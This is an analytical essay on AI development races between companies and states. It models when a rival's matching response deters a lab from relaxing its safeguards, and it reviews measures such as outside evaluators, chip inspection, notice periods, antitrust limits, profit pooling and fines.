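The following calculation is an illustration and does not estimate any real race. Two equally capable developers compete for a prize worth $Z$. The race ends at rate $\mu$, so it lasts $1/\mu$ on average. Whoever is ahead when it ends wins the prize, and they split it if they are tied. If either developer relaxes its safeguards, disaster destroys the prize with probability $d$, and this probability is no higher if both do. Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models, which earn profits until disaster strikes, these developers care only about the prize.

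Under mutual restraint, each expects $Z/2$. Suppose that A relaxes at the start and B matches after a lag of $L$, which puts them level again. The race ends before B's response with probability $1-e^{-\mu L}$, and A then takes the whole prize. Otherwise they tie. A can therefore expect

$$(1-d)\,Z\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\mu L}\right).$$

This is no more than $Z/2$, so that restraint pays, if

$$e^{-\mu L}\ \ge\ 2-\frac{1}{1-d}.$$

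The size of the prize cancels out. The table gives the critical lag for a race that lasts 24 months on average.

| Chance that relaxing causes disaster, $d$ | Critical lag |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 months |
| 10% | 2.8 months |
| 20% | 6.9 months |
| 30% | 13.4 months |
| 40% | 26.4 months |
| 50% or more | No limit |

For small risks, the critical lag is slightly more than $d$ times the average length of the race. A two-week response to an open release would be fast enough to deter A in every row. A rival might need nine months to match a secret change of internal rules, and a response that slow would deter A only if A put the chance of disaster at 24 per cent or more. Developers that think their shortcuts are safe are the hardest to deter, even if they are wrong.

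The response also has to be very likely. If B matches with probability $q$, the left side of the condition becomes $qe^{-\mu L}$. When $d$ is 20 per cent, even an instant response deters A only if A thinks it at least 75 per cent likely. When $d$ is 5 per cent, the threshold rises to 95 per cent. With the 5-3-1 payoffs, any probability over 50 per cent was enough.

All this assumes that matching erases the lead. If A's lead lasts to the end, A wins no matter when the race ends and can expect $(1-d)Z$. Any positive lag then defeats deterrence if $d$ is below one half. A one-day head start is worth as much as a one-year head start, so B gains nothing by responding faster unless it can respond instantly.

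Real developers also earn money during the race, and a matching response threatens that income. Suppose that the 5-3-1 payoffs are yearly incomes, the race lasts one year on average, and relaxing carries no risk of disaster. Adding a prize of $Z$ at the end gives these critical lags:

| Prize, $Z$ | Matching erases the lead | Lead lasts to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months |
| 2 | 6.1 months | 3.5 months |
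| 4 | 4.9 months | 0 |
| 8 | 3.5 months | 0 |
| 32 | 1.3 months | 0 |

A prize of 4, worth only 16 months of income under mutual restraint, makes deterrence impossible if the lead lasts. If matching erases the lead, B still has almost five months to respond.

### Copying a rival in short and long races

A widely used model of AI races includes a strategy much like a matching clause. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two teams that need a fixed number of development rounds to reach "AI supremacy" in some field. A safe team moves at speed 1 and pays a safety cost each round. An unsafe team avoids that cost and moves faster, but risks a setback that would make it lose everything it has earned. Each round, the teams split a market in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish takes a large prize.

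With a market worth 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and an unsafe speed of 1.5, a team earns the following in a round, provided that nobody detects unsafe work:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Team is unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. This copying amounts to a matching clause with a lag of one round. Han and his co-authors modeled a population of 100 players who imitate whichever strategies earn more, and calculated which strategies would spread.

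In a short race, the prize is much larger than the income from each round. Copying then does no better than always being safe, because the copier falls half a step behind in the first round, never catches up with a rival that stays unsafe, and gets none of the prize. Both strategies prevail over constant unsafe development only if the risk of a setback exceeds $1-1/(3s)$, where $s$ is the unsafe speed, or 78 per cent at a speed of 1.5. Two safe teams would earn more than two unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 33 per cent, so between 33 and 78 per cent competition drives the teams to an outcome that is worse for both. With five teams, the upper end of this range rises to 94 per cent.

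In a long race, the prize is small compared with the income from all the rounds, and copying works much better. If nobody detects unsafe work, copying beats constant unsafe development once the risk of a setback reaches 25 per cent, while unconditional safety needs a risk of 64 per cent. Losing half a step at the start barely hurts the copier, and its rival then faces an opponent that matches it in every later round. When detection is likely, however, unconditional safety does better than copying.

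Han and colleagues conclude that policymakers should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races, because two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones up to a risk of 50 per cent. They count only the racers' own earnings. In an extension, a setback also harms the safe rival, but the thresholds for short races stay the same because a losing team already has no share of the prize.

### People racing for a prize

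Han and Elias Fernández Domingos later tested a version of this game on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online and included 338 in the main analysis. Participants played in pairs as rival companies and saw each other's choices after every round. A safe choice moved a company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward, so its expected length was nine rounds.

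The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. The round payoffs, which were the same as in the table above, form a game that theorists call "deadlock". Both players earn more when both relax their safeguards (2 each) than when both keep them (1 each), so matching a rival's relaxed safeguards does not punish it within a single round.

The risk of a setback changes this over the whole race. A player who won or tied could lose all its earnings. The probability of that loss rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 61 each when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 when it is 60 per cent and 7 when it is 90 per cent.

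Participants responded much less to differences in the maximum risk than the payoffs would suggest. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was lowest, and 56 per cent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted a difference between those two higher levels. Participants' general willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices.

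The rival's previous move was the best predictor of what a participant would choose. In one of the main analyses, the odds that a participant chose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it. People evidently match without having promised to, so a developer has some reason to expect a response even without a matching clause.

The evidence on race position is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 per cent. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After a round in which a player had been unsafe and the rival safe, a larger lead slightly raised the odds of an unsafe choice. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses that they had not planned.

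In their accompanying model, a developer that is unsafe once and safe thereafter beats an always-safe rival by half a step and wins the prize, at almost no risk. A developer that copies its rival would catch up by being unsafe for one round in return, but it stays half a step behind one that is always unsafe. At the highest risk, being behind becomes an advantage, because only winners can suffer a setback.

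*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports results from the same game with language models as players. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. These figures are weak evidence of strategy unless the models can follow the game. The researchers also audited a separate model, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 per cent of the time.

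### How much of the speed is due to the prize

Few real prizes would go entirely to a developer that was one day ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a prize that favours a developer that arrives early but does not guarantee that it wins. Three laboratories pass through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three.

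Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a given rival by $e^{\kappa}$. Gan sets $\kappa$ at 0.075, so a laboratory that finishes a year ahead of both its rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning. As $\kappa$ grows, the contest approaches a winner-take-all race.

| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
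| Racing, prize twice as sensitive to a head start | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, prize half as sensitive to a head start | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Racing, prize independent of arrival dates | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The laboratories race for two main reasons. Arriving earlier improves their chance of the prize, and each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. (They also discount later rewards slightly.) These reasons reinforce each other, so how much the prize contributes depends on which one Gan removes first. If the prize stops depending on arrival dates, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the fall that a common rule achieves. But if each laboratory first has to count all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33 per cent,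 and removing the contest for the prize then accounts for only 39 per cent of the total fall.

| Chance of catastrophe when racing | Contest's share, removed first | Contest's share, removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

The model shows how strongly a head start would have to count for the contest to explain the laboratories' speed. These shares are not evidence that prizes cause real laboratories to hurry, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose $\kappa$ so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research.

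The model also doesn't test a matching clause, because each laboratory chooses one research share for the whole period and can't react when a rival speeds up. It does show that one laboratory acting alone achieves little. If one adopts the common-rule share and the others choose their best reply, the others cut their shares only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent.

Gan's kind of prize nevertheless makes a lasting lead less of a problem for deterrence. Return to two developers and suppose that A, having relaxed first, finishes $h$ months ahead. Its chance of winning is $1/(1+e^{-\kappa h})$, and relaxing fails to pay if the chance of disaster is at least

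$$\frac{1-e^{-\kappa h}}{2}.$$

| A's lead at the finish | A's chance of winning | Chance of disaster that deters A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 52% | 3.6% |
| 3 months | 56% | 10% |
| 6 months | 61% | 18% |
| 12 months | 71% | 30% |
| Any lead, winner takes all | 100% | 50% |

Speed of response matters again because it determines the size of the lead. If the lead is one sixth of the response lag, as in the earlier monitoring example, and the chance of disaster is 5 per cent, deterrence would hold for lags of up to about 8.4 months. With the same lasting lead but a winner-take-all prize, deterrence would fail at any positive lag. The result depends on Gan's value of $\kappa$, which nobody has measured.

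### When a disaster is worse than losing

The calculations so far treat a disaster as no worse than defeat, since the developer gets nothing either way. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption and argue that self-interest can then favour a moratorium.

In the model, two states each choose once between racing towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and pausing. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage and equals 1 if the winner takes all. If the winner loses control, both states lose $C$, which can be greater than 1. The last parameter, $\sigma$, is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When $\sigma$ is low, a small advantage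 almost guarantees victory.

For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following thresholds:

| Winner's advantage, $W$ | Uncertainty, $\sigma$ | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | $C$ of 1.6 or more | $C$ of 8.9 or more |
| 1 | 0.2 | $C$ of 0.8 or more | $C$ of 2.2 or more |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | $C$ of 0.8 or more | $C$ of 5.9 or more |

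In the first row, both states race if they think a loss of control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If one state is well ahead, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the other races.

Matching would be most useful in the range where both states race. Instant matching would leave them a choice between pausing together and racing together. With equal states and a winner-take-all prize, a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each state and a joint race is worth $0.425-0.15C$, so the pause is better even if $C$ is zero.

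A high cost of disaster also helps when a lead lasts to the end. In the first illustration, A was deterred only by a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If a disaster costs A a further $C$ times the value of the prize, the threshold falls to

$$d=\frac{1}{2(1+C)},$$

which is 25 per cent when $C$ is 1 and 5 per cent when $C$ is 9.

A pre-emption model by Tan (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that the expected loss from a misaligned system doesn't affect when a developer moves. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains that the leader and the follower in that model expect the same loss, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. The disagreement with less bleak accounts is about what happens if a developer doesn't race. A developer that expects its rival to race anyway will face the danger whatever it does, and may as well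 try to win. If it expects its rival to match its restraint, the danger counts fully against moving first. A credible matching clause encourages the second expectation, but only if the rival also believes that its own restraint will be safe.

Companies might not count a very high $C$ in full. A company can't lose more than everything it owns, so a disaster that kills millions costs its shareholders no more than bankruptcy. The people who run it have more to lose and may take that into account. Governments have stronger reasons to count the full cost, but they may fear defeat more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

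Roussel and colleagues think governments and the public increasingly see the danger as high. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes, but acknowledge that room for a moratorium currently appears limited. A government may also be unwilling to give up a lead even when polls show concern.

### Whether AI has a finish line

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a clearly defined goal, which is why nobody speaks of a race for economic output. They think a decisive strategic advantage would qualify as a goal but can't see what else would. They also doubt that the first developer of AGI would gain such an advantage. If it didn't, the losers would not be at its mercy and might catch up.

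AI competition has looked open-ended so far, since the lead has changed hands both in capability and among business customers. But a lead that speeds up further research might eventually become too large for anyone to close, which would end the race in practice even without a clear end date.

World domination is also an odd prize for a company. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the American–Chinese race began largely as a fiction and that the actual race to AGI is mainly between US-based companies. If so, the companies with matching clauses are under the same government, which would be unlikely to let one of them keep a decisive military advantage. The prize would more plausibly be commercial, and customers can change suppliers. A softer prize like Gan's seems to describe that contest better than winner-take-all.

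Han and colleagues concede that AGI could require solutions to many separate problems, each with its own race. This would help deterrence, because a developer that lost the first race could respond in the next. Suppose that A wins one prize by relaxing its safeguards, that its lead doesn't carry over, and that both developers relax and tie in every later race. Each race with relaxed safeguards has probability $d$ of causing a disaster that ends the whole series. A then does worse than under mutual restraint if there are at least three equal prizes in all when $d$ is 20 per cent, or at least six when $d$ is 5 per cent.

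A finish line can affect developers' choices even if they aren't sure it exists. In the calculation with yearly incomes, a one-in-four chance of a prize worth 8 has the same effect as a certain prize of 2. If the lead would last to the end, the one-in-four chance cuts the critical lag from 8.3 months to 3.5, and a one-in-two chance cuts it to zero.

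## Ways to shorten the delay or shrink the gain

Nuclear arms negotiators faced this timing problem long before AI developers did. A country that secretly broke a treaty could build a lead before anyone noticed, so the others had to be able to respond before that lead mattered. The negotiators' standards, and their arguments over whether any standard was enough, are a useful test for the measures companies and governments now propose for AI.

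### The timing test in arms control

In 1988 the US Senate was considering the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, told senators that "effective verification" meant that if the Soviet Union broke the treaty in a militarily significant way, the United States would find out early enough to respond and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". This standard allows small breaches. It requires only that detection and response together take less time than the violation takes to benefit the violator, which means that the response lag must be shorter than the critical lag.

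The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has quantified the first half of that test. Its standard agreement with governments lists "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection" as an aim. How early detection must come depends on how long a state would need to turn the diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The figures below come from the agency's safeguards glossary and apply to roughly enough material for one weapon, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

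| Material | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure unused compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The agency inspects more often where the material is more dangerous, but in the first two rows of the table it can still be too late. A state that diverted plutonium metal could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before the detection deadline. The detection goals also exclude the time governments need to agree on a response. Reporting rules for AI are cruder still because they use fixed intervals, with quarterly summaries and reports every three to six months. These intervals don't shrink when faster progress makes a month of concealment more valuable.

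In *The Abolition* (1984), Jonathan Schell proposed something very close to a matching clause. Countries would destroy their nuclear weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them, and each would refrain from rearming because it knew the others could do the same. Schell also wanted to allow defences against a few hidden bombs, so that a small head start would be worth little.

Thomas Schelling, who had studied the deterrent value of rearmament since the early 1960s, warned in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009) that several countries would have plans to rebuild at short notice, and that in a crisis "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt". Charles Glaser similarly argued in *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (1998) that a race to rearm could give the winner a decisive advantage, so each side would fear starting late.

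They disagreed mainly about what the first few weapons would be worth. If those weapons would win the contest, the other side's ability to build its own a month later is no deterrent. Schell's proposal might work, though, if defences could stop the weapons or the other side's factories would survive them. Measures for AI can likewise speed up the response or make the head start less valuable.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

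Noticing a secret change of safeguards is the slowest step in answering it, and can take seven months under Anthropic's reporting schedule. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and its evaluators had begun work by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

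A rival with a matching clause needs to know only whether certain safeguards are still running, so a company wouldn't have to reveal the methods it wants to keep secret. Evaluators could publish one line a month confirming that the company still monitors its internal models and still tests them before use. A missing line would alert rivals within a month. The company would have to let the evaluators publish without its approval. Otherwise, it could hold the statement back for reasons that outsiders couldn't check.

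Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank supervisors have an effect because they are backed by serious government penalties. This objection is strong if evaluators are supposed to protect the public by themselves. It is weaker where rivals have matching clauses, because the rivals' response is then the penalty and the evaluators only have to trigger it. If deterrence failed, however, the public would still be left with two careless developers instead of one.

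A commitment by one company also speeds up detection in only one direction. Rivals can now learn sooner if Anthropic relaxes its safeguards, which strengthens their threat to do the same, but Anthropic can't monitor their laboratories any better than before. It does gain credibility, which makes it safer for rivals to hold back too.

Companies could also inspect each other. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. The deal would have done little to shorten the longest delays, which concern internal models.

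*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes a proposal from Amodei to require companies to complete a risk assessment whenever they begin training a frontier model or begin using one internally. Sensitive details would go only to evaluators or regulators. The start of training is a much better trigger than a reporting date because it comes before the model can help its developer. Disclosure can still provoke the race it is meant to prevent if rivals mistake a bigger training run for a weaker safeguard. Disclosing information about the safeguards themselves reduces this risk. Faster detection can also make a joint stop harder to arrange between firms that already distrust each other.

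### What the White House Accord adds

The widest commitment to outside checks so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Accord calls for four layers of control:

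1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord originally had no timetable. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

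The Accord sends the auditor's findings to the company's own board, not to the rivals who need to know whether its safeguards have slipped. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that the government task force on AI has told companies to report incidents, but a report to officials doesn't alert competitors either. However, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Rivals might learn of a lapse sooner at those meetings than from any published report, and common standards would at least make it easier to tell when a company had fallen below them.

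The Accord contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes a vague reference to future laws and reports that Amodei, who signed, called the pact only "a start". On paper, a company that broke it would lose only some goodwill in Washington, though that may matter to firms that depend on government contracts and permits.

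### Counting and inspecting chips

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to count than safeguards. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed checking compliance with rules on large training runs by having chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then compare the snapshots from a random sample of chips with the runs the developer had declared.

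The sample can be small. If a hidden run uses a share $h$ of a developer's chips and inspectors examine $n$ of them at random, they find at least one from the hidden run with probability

$$1-(1-h)^n.$$

If a run uses 2 per cent of a developer's chips, inspecting 150 chips at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that is part of the run, whether the developer owns ten thousand chips or a million. If inspections are quarterly and the first one after the run starts catches it, the run will have gone undetected for a month and a half on average and three months at most.

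The main objection is that developers could evade inspection. The calculation works only if inspectors know where all the chips are, and a developer could rent some abroad or use an undeclared data centre. Records of chip sales and electricity use would catch some of this evasion, and it would be hard to supply a hidden site large enough to overtake the leaders without being noticed. But a developer might still be able to hide a site large enough to gain a month or two, and better training methods make smaller runs more powerful.

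Chip counts also miss the least visible way to relax safeguards. A developer can switch off its safety monitoring and use the freed computing power for research without changing the number of chips it owns. Only a record of what the chips were doing would show the change, and companies will resist handing over such records far more than they resist having their chips counted.

### Notice periods and responses agreed in advance

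A rival could respond without a lag if the first mover had to announce its plans early enough. With a notice period of $N$ and a response that takes $L$, the first mover is alone for $L-N$, or not at all if the notice is longer than the response. Thirty days' notice would be ample for an open release, which a rival can match in about two weeks, but it would only cut the lead from eight months to about seven for a stronger model that takes the rival eight months to train.

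Arms control treaties have used notice periods for decades. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and the INF Treaty required six. A determined party can get around such a rule. North Korea gave notice of its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect, and in 2003 announced that it needed only one more day. Even when a party skips the notice, the violation gives rivals something definite to respond to, but only if someone sees the move that required notice. Notice periods therefore depend on evaluators or inspections.

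A presidential order in June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day window in which national security agencies can examine the American models most capable of hacking, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The window is a kind of notice period, but it doesn't shorten a rival's response lag because the agencies have no role in warning competitors. It does give the government time to prepare, though the agencies can't block a release.

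Developers could also decide faster. A board could approve a response in advance, name the event that triggers it, and leave management only to confirm that the event has happened. This would turn the "may" in today's clauses into something close to a promise, which matters at least as much as the time saved. The table shows how long a developer would take to match a secret change in a rival's rules, based on the earlier estimates for the slow case. The figures assume that monthly statements from evaluators cut the wait to one month and confirmation to one week, and that a response agreed in advance cuts the decision from five weeks to one.

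| Measures in place | Time to match the rival's rules |
|---|---|
| None | 9.3 months |
| Response agreed in advance | 8.4 months |
| Evaluators' monthly statements | 2.6 months |
| Both | 1.7 months |

With the 5-3-1 payoffs and a discount rate of 100 per cent, the critical lag is 8.3 months if the first mover keeps no lead. Faster decisions alone leave the response lag slightly above 8.3 months, while evaluators bring it well below.

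An automatic response could be set off by a false alarm, and Schelling feared this kind of readiness on all sides. It would also commit a developer to weakening its safeguards when a rival had already made the world less safe. Both problems would be smaller if the agreed response were something else, such as starting a training run the developer had been holding back or ending research sharing with the rival. The developer could reverse either step if the alarm turned out to be false, though by then a training run might have caused much of what the restraint was meant to prevent.

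### Slowing everyone at once

The measures above try to make relaxing safeguards unprofitable, but they leave each developer free to do it. In 2026 many people inside the companies began asking for a way to slow all of them. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They include OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's founders.

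The statement asks for the ability to slow down and leaves open when to use it. The signatories say they turned to government because "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one laboratory from slowing alone, a reason that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) stresses. Some signatories have doubts about the remedy, which they express in comments on the statement's website quoted by The Decoder. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, would rather the laboratories designed the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in.

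Amodei turned the idea into a plan in September. After embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would adopt common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. The last step would be to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make them safer. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf is less impressed, partly because Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow, and a limit that froze everyone's position would benefit the leader.

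In November Amodei added more specific rules, which Stanton summarises. One is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself without human involvement. A developer might have to wait a set period before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of this kind and has delayed the training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

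A wait before each new model starts improving its successor slows the growth of a compounding lead because it lengthens each turn of the loop. If each turn normally takes 60 days, a 14-day wait makes it 74, so the lead grows about 19 per cent more slowly. For a lead whose value doubles every four months, with the same ceiling as before, the critical lag rises from 26 days to about 34. That is a useful improvement from a modest rule, but only if every developer follows it. A company that waits alone slows its own loop and gives its rivals more to gain from relaxing their safeguards. A two-month delay in training would set it back even further, since the four leading developers were at most about four months apart in May.

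One objection to slowing down is that it would hurt the wider economy. Roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios, so investors and governments have much to lose from even a temporary limit. Amodei answers that progress would still seem fast. The objection about foreign competition carries more weight in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out an American pause, saying that China would carry on, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

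The size of the American lead roughly indicates how long American developers could slow down before Chinese ones catch up. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and American ones advance at half their normal pace, the lead lasts 14 months. It would last longer if Chinese progress depends on copying American models, because a slower leader gives followers less to copy. Amodei would also tighten controls on chips, cut off remote access to data centres and crack down on distillation. A slowdown that outlasts the lead needs China's cooperation. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with Beijing. The hotline could bring news of an accident sooner, but it wouldn't reveal a secret training run.

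Foreign rivals can also undo a domestic agreement by triggering the matching clauses. OpenAI's clause applies wherever the rival is based, so a careless release in China could permit OpenAI to loosen its safeguards even if every American rival kept to the agreement.

### What antitrust law allows

Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly is hard to see as anything else. On 18 September, days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman thought work on safety need not wait for one.

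In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's appeal for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November also mostly opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

The legal risk probably differs from one measure to the next. A company can hire evaluators or publish its own safety tests without any agreement with a rival. Common testing standards resemble the technical standards that other industries set together. A joint limit on the pace of development is much riskier, and Amodei concedes that some of the most effective forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. Announcements can also create legal risk. The US government's case against the airlines in the 1990s concerned fares that they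 announced in advance and could revise after seeing how competitors reacted. That practice closely resembles a notice period followed by a matching response.

Companies avoid most of this difficulty if the government sets the rule, because they then obey a law instead of making an agreement. But Congress may take years to pass a law, while a promise between companies could begin next month.

### Making the lead worth less

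Even a perfect alarm leaves the first mover with whatever it gained before the alarm went off. Requiring developers to publish new training methods after a short delay would reduce that gain, because a lead that came from a better idea would fade once rivals had adopted it. In the earlier calculation, turning a permanent lead into one that lasts three months on average raises the critical lag from 3.8 months to 6.9. But sharing can't remove a lead that comes from having more chips. It would also give every discovery to foreign rivals and careless developers, and companies would have less reason to pay for research.

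Sharing safety research has fewer drawbacks. With a cheaper way to monitor models, a developer saves less by not monitoring them, so sharing one lowers the temptation to relax without helping anyone build a more powerful system. Amodei counts on both shared research and competition for staff as parts of a "race to the top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If a developer that relaxed alone lost 0.5 per period because recruits and customers went elsewhere, the critical lag would rise from 8.3 months to 10.2. But recruits can't punish shortcuts they don't know about, so competition for staff does little to deter secret ones.

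Developers could also share the profits. Suppose two of them pool a share of their earnings and divide it equally. On the 5-3-1 payoffs, pooling half lowers the reward for relaxing alone from 5 to 3.75 and raises the critical lag to 15.6 months. If they pool 80 per cent, relaxing brings no gain even if the rival never responds. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a milder, related idea in 2020, the windfall clause, under which companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits.

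Pooling even helps where speed of response is useless. Take the earlier race for a single prize in which the first mover's lead lasts to the end and relaxing brings a chance $d$ of a disaster that destroys the prize. Relaxing then fails to pay if

$$z \ \ge\ 2-\frac{1}{1-d}.$$

A fine has the same effect if its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it equals $z/2$ of the prize.

| Chance of disaster, $d$ | Share to pool | Fine, if certain | Fine, if 50% likely |
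|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 47% of the prize | 95% of the prize |
| 10% | 89% | 44% | 89% |
| 20% | 75% | 38% | 75% |
| 40% | 33% | 17% | 33% |

Developers would have to share a very large part of their profits unless relaxing safeguards is obviously dangerous. Pooling profits is also one of the clearest offences in antitrust law. In 1969 the US Supreme Court ruled against two Tucson newspapers that had fixed prices and pooled their profits, and Congress had to pass an exemption for newspapers the following year. AI companies would need a similar exemption. Developers that share most of what they earn also have little reason to make better products, which is a real loss if AI is as useful as they expect.

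Fines don't have that drawback, because a developer that keeps its safeguards pays nothing. Present fines are far too small to replace a rival's response. California's SB 53 allows up to a million dollars per violation, while Anthropic has described to investors a path to a valuation above two trillion dollars. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but these are still well below the figures in the table. Courts also can't collect from a company that has gone bankrupt or, in the most extreme scenario, has become more powerful than the government.

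A power to block is less vulnerable to these problems because the regulator acts before the developer has collected its gain. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei first proposed letting the government block the deployment of models that fail outside tests. By November, his proposal also covered internal use and frontier training. The extension matters for deterrence because a ban on sales alone would deprive a developer of customers but leave it free to use the model for research, which is how a lead compounds.

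### Against leads that last or grow

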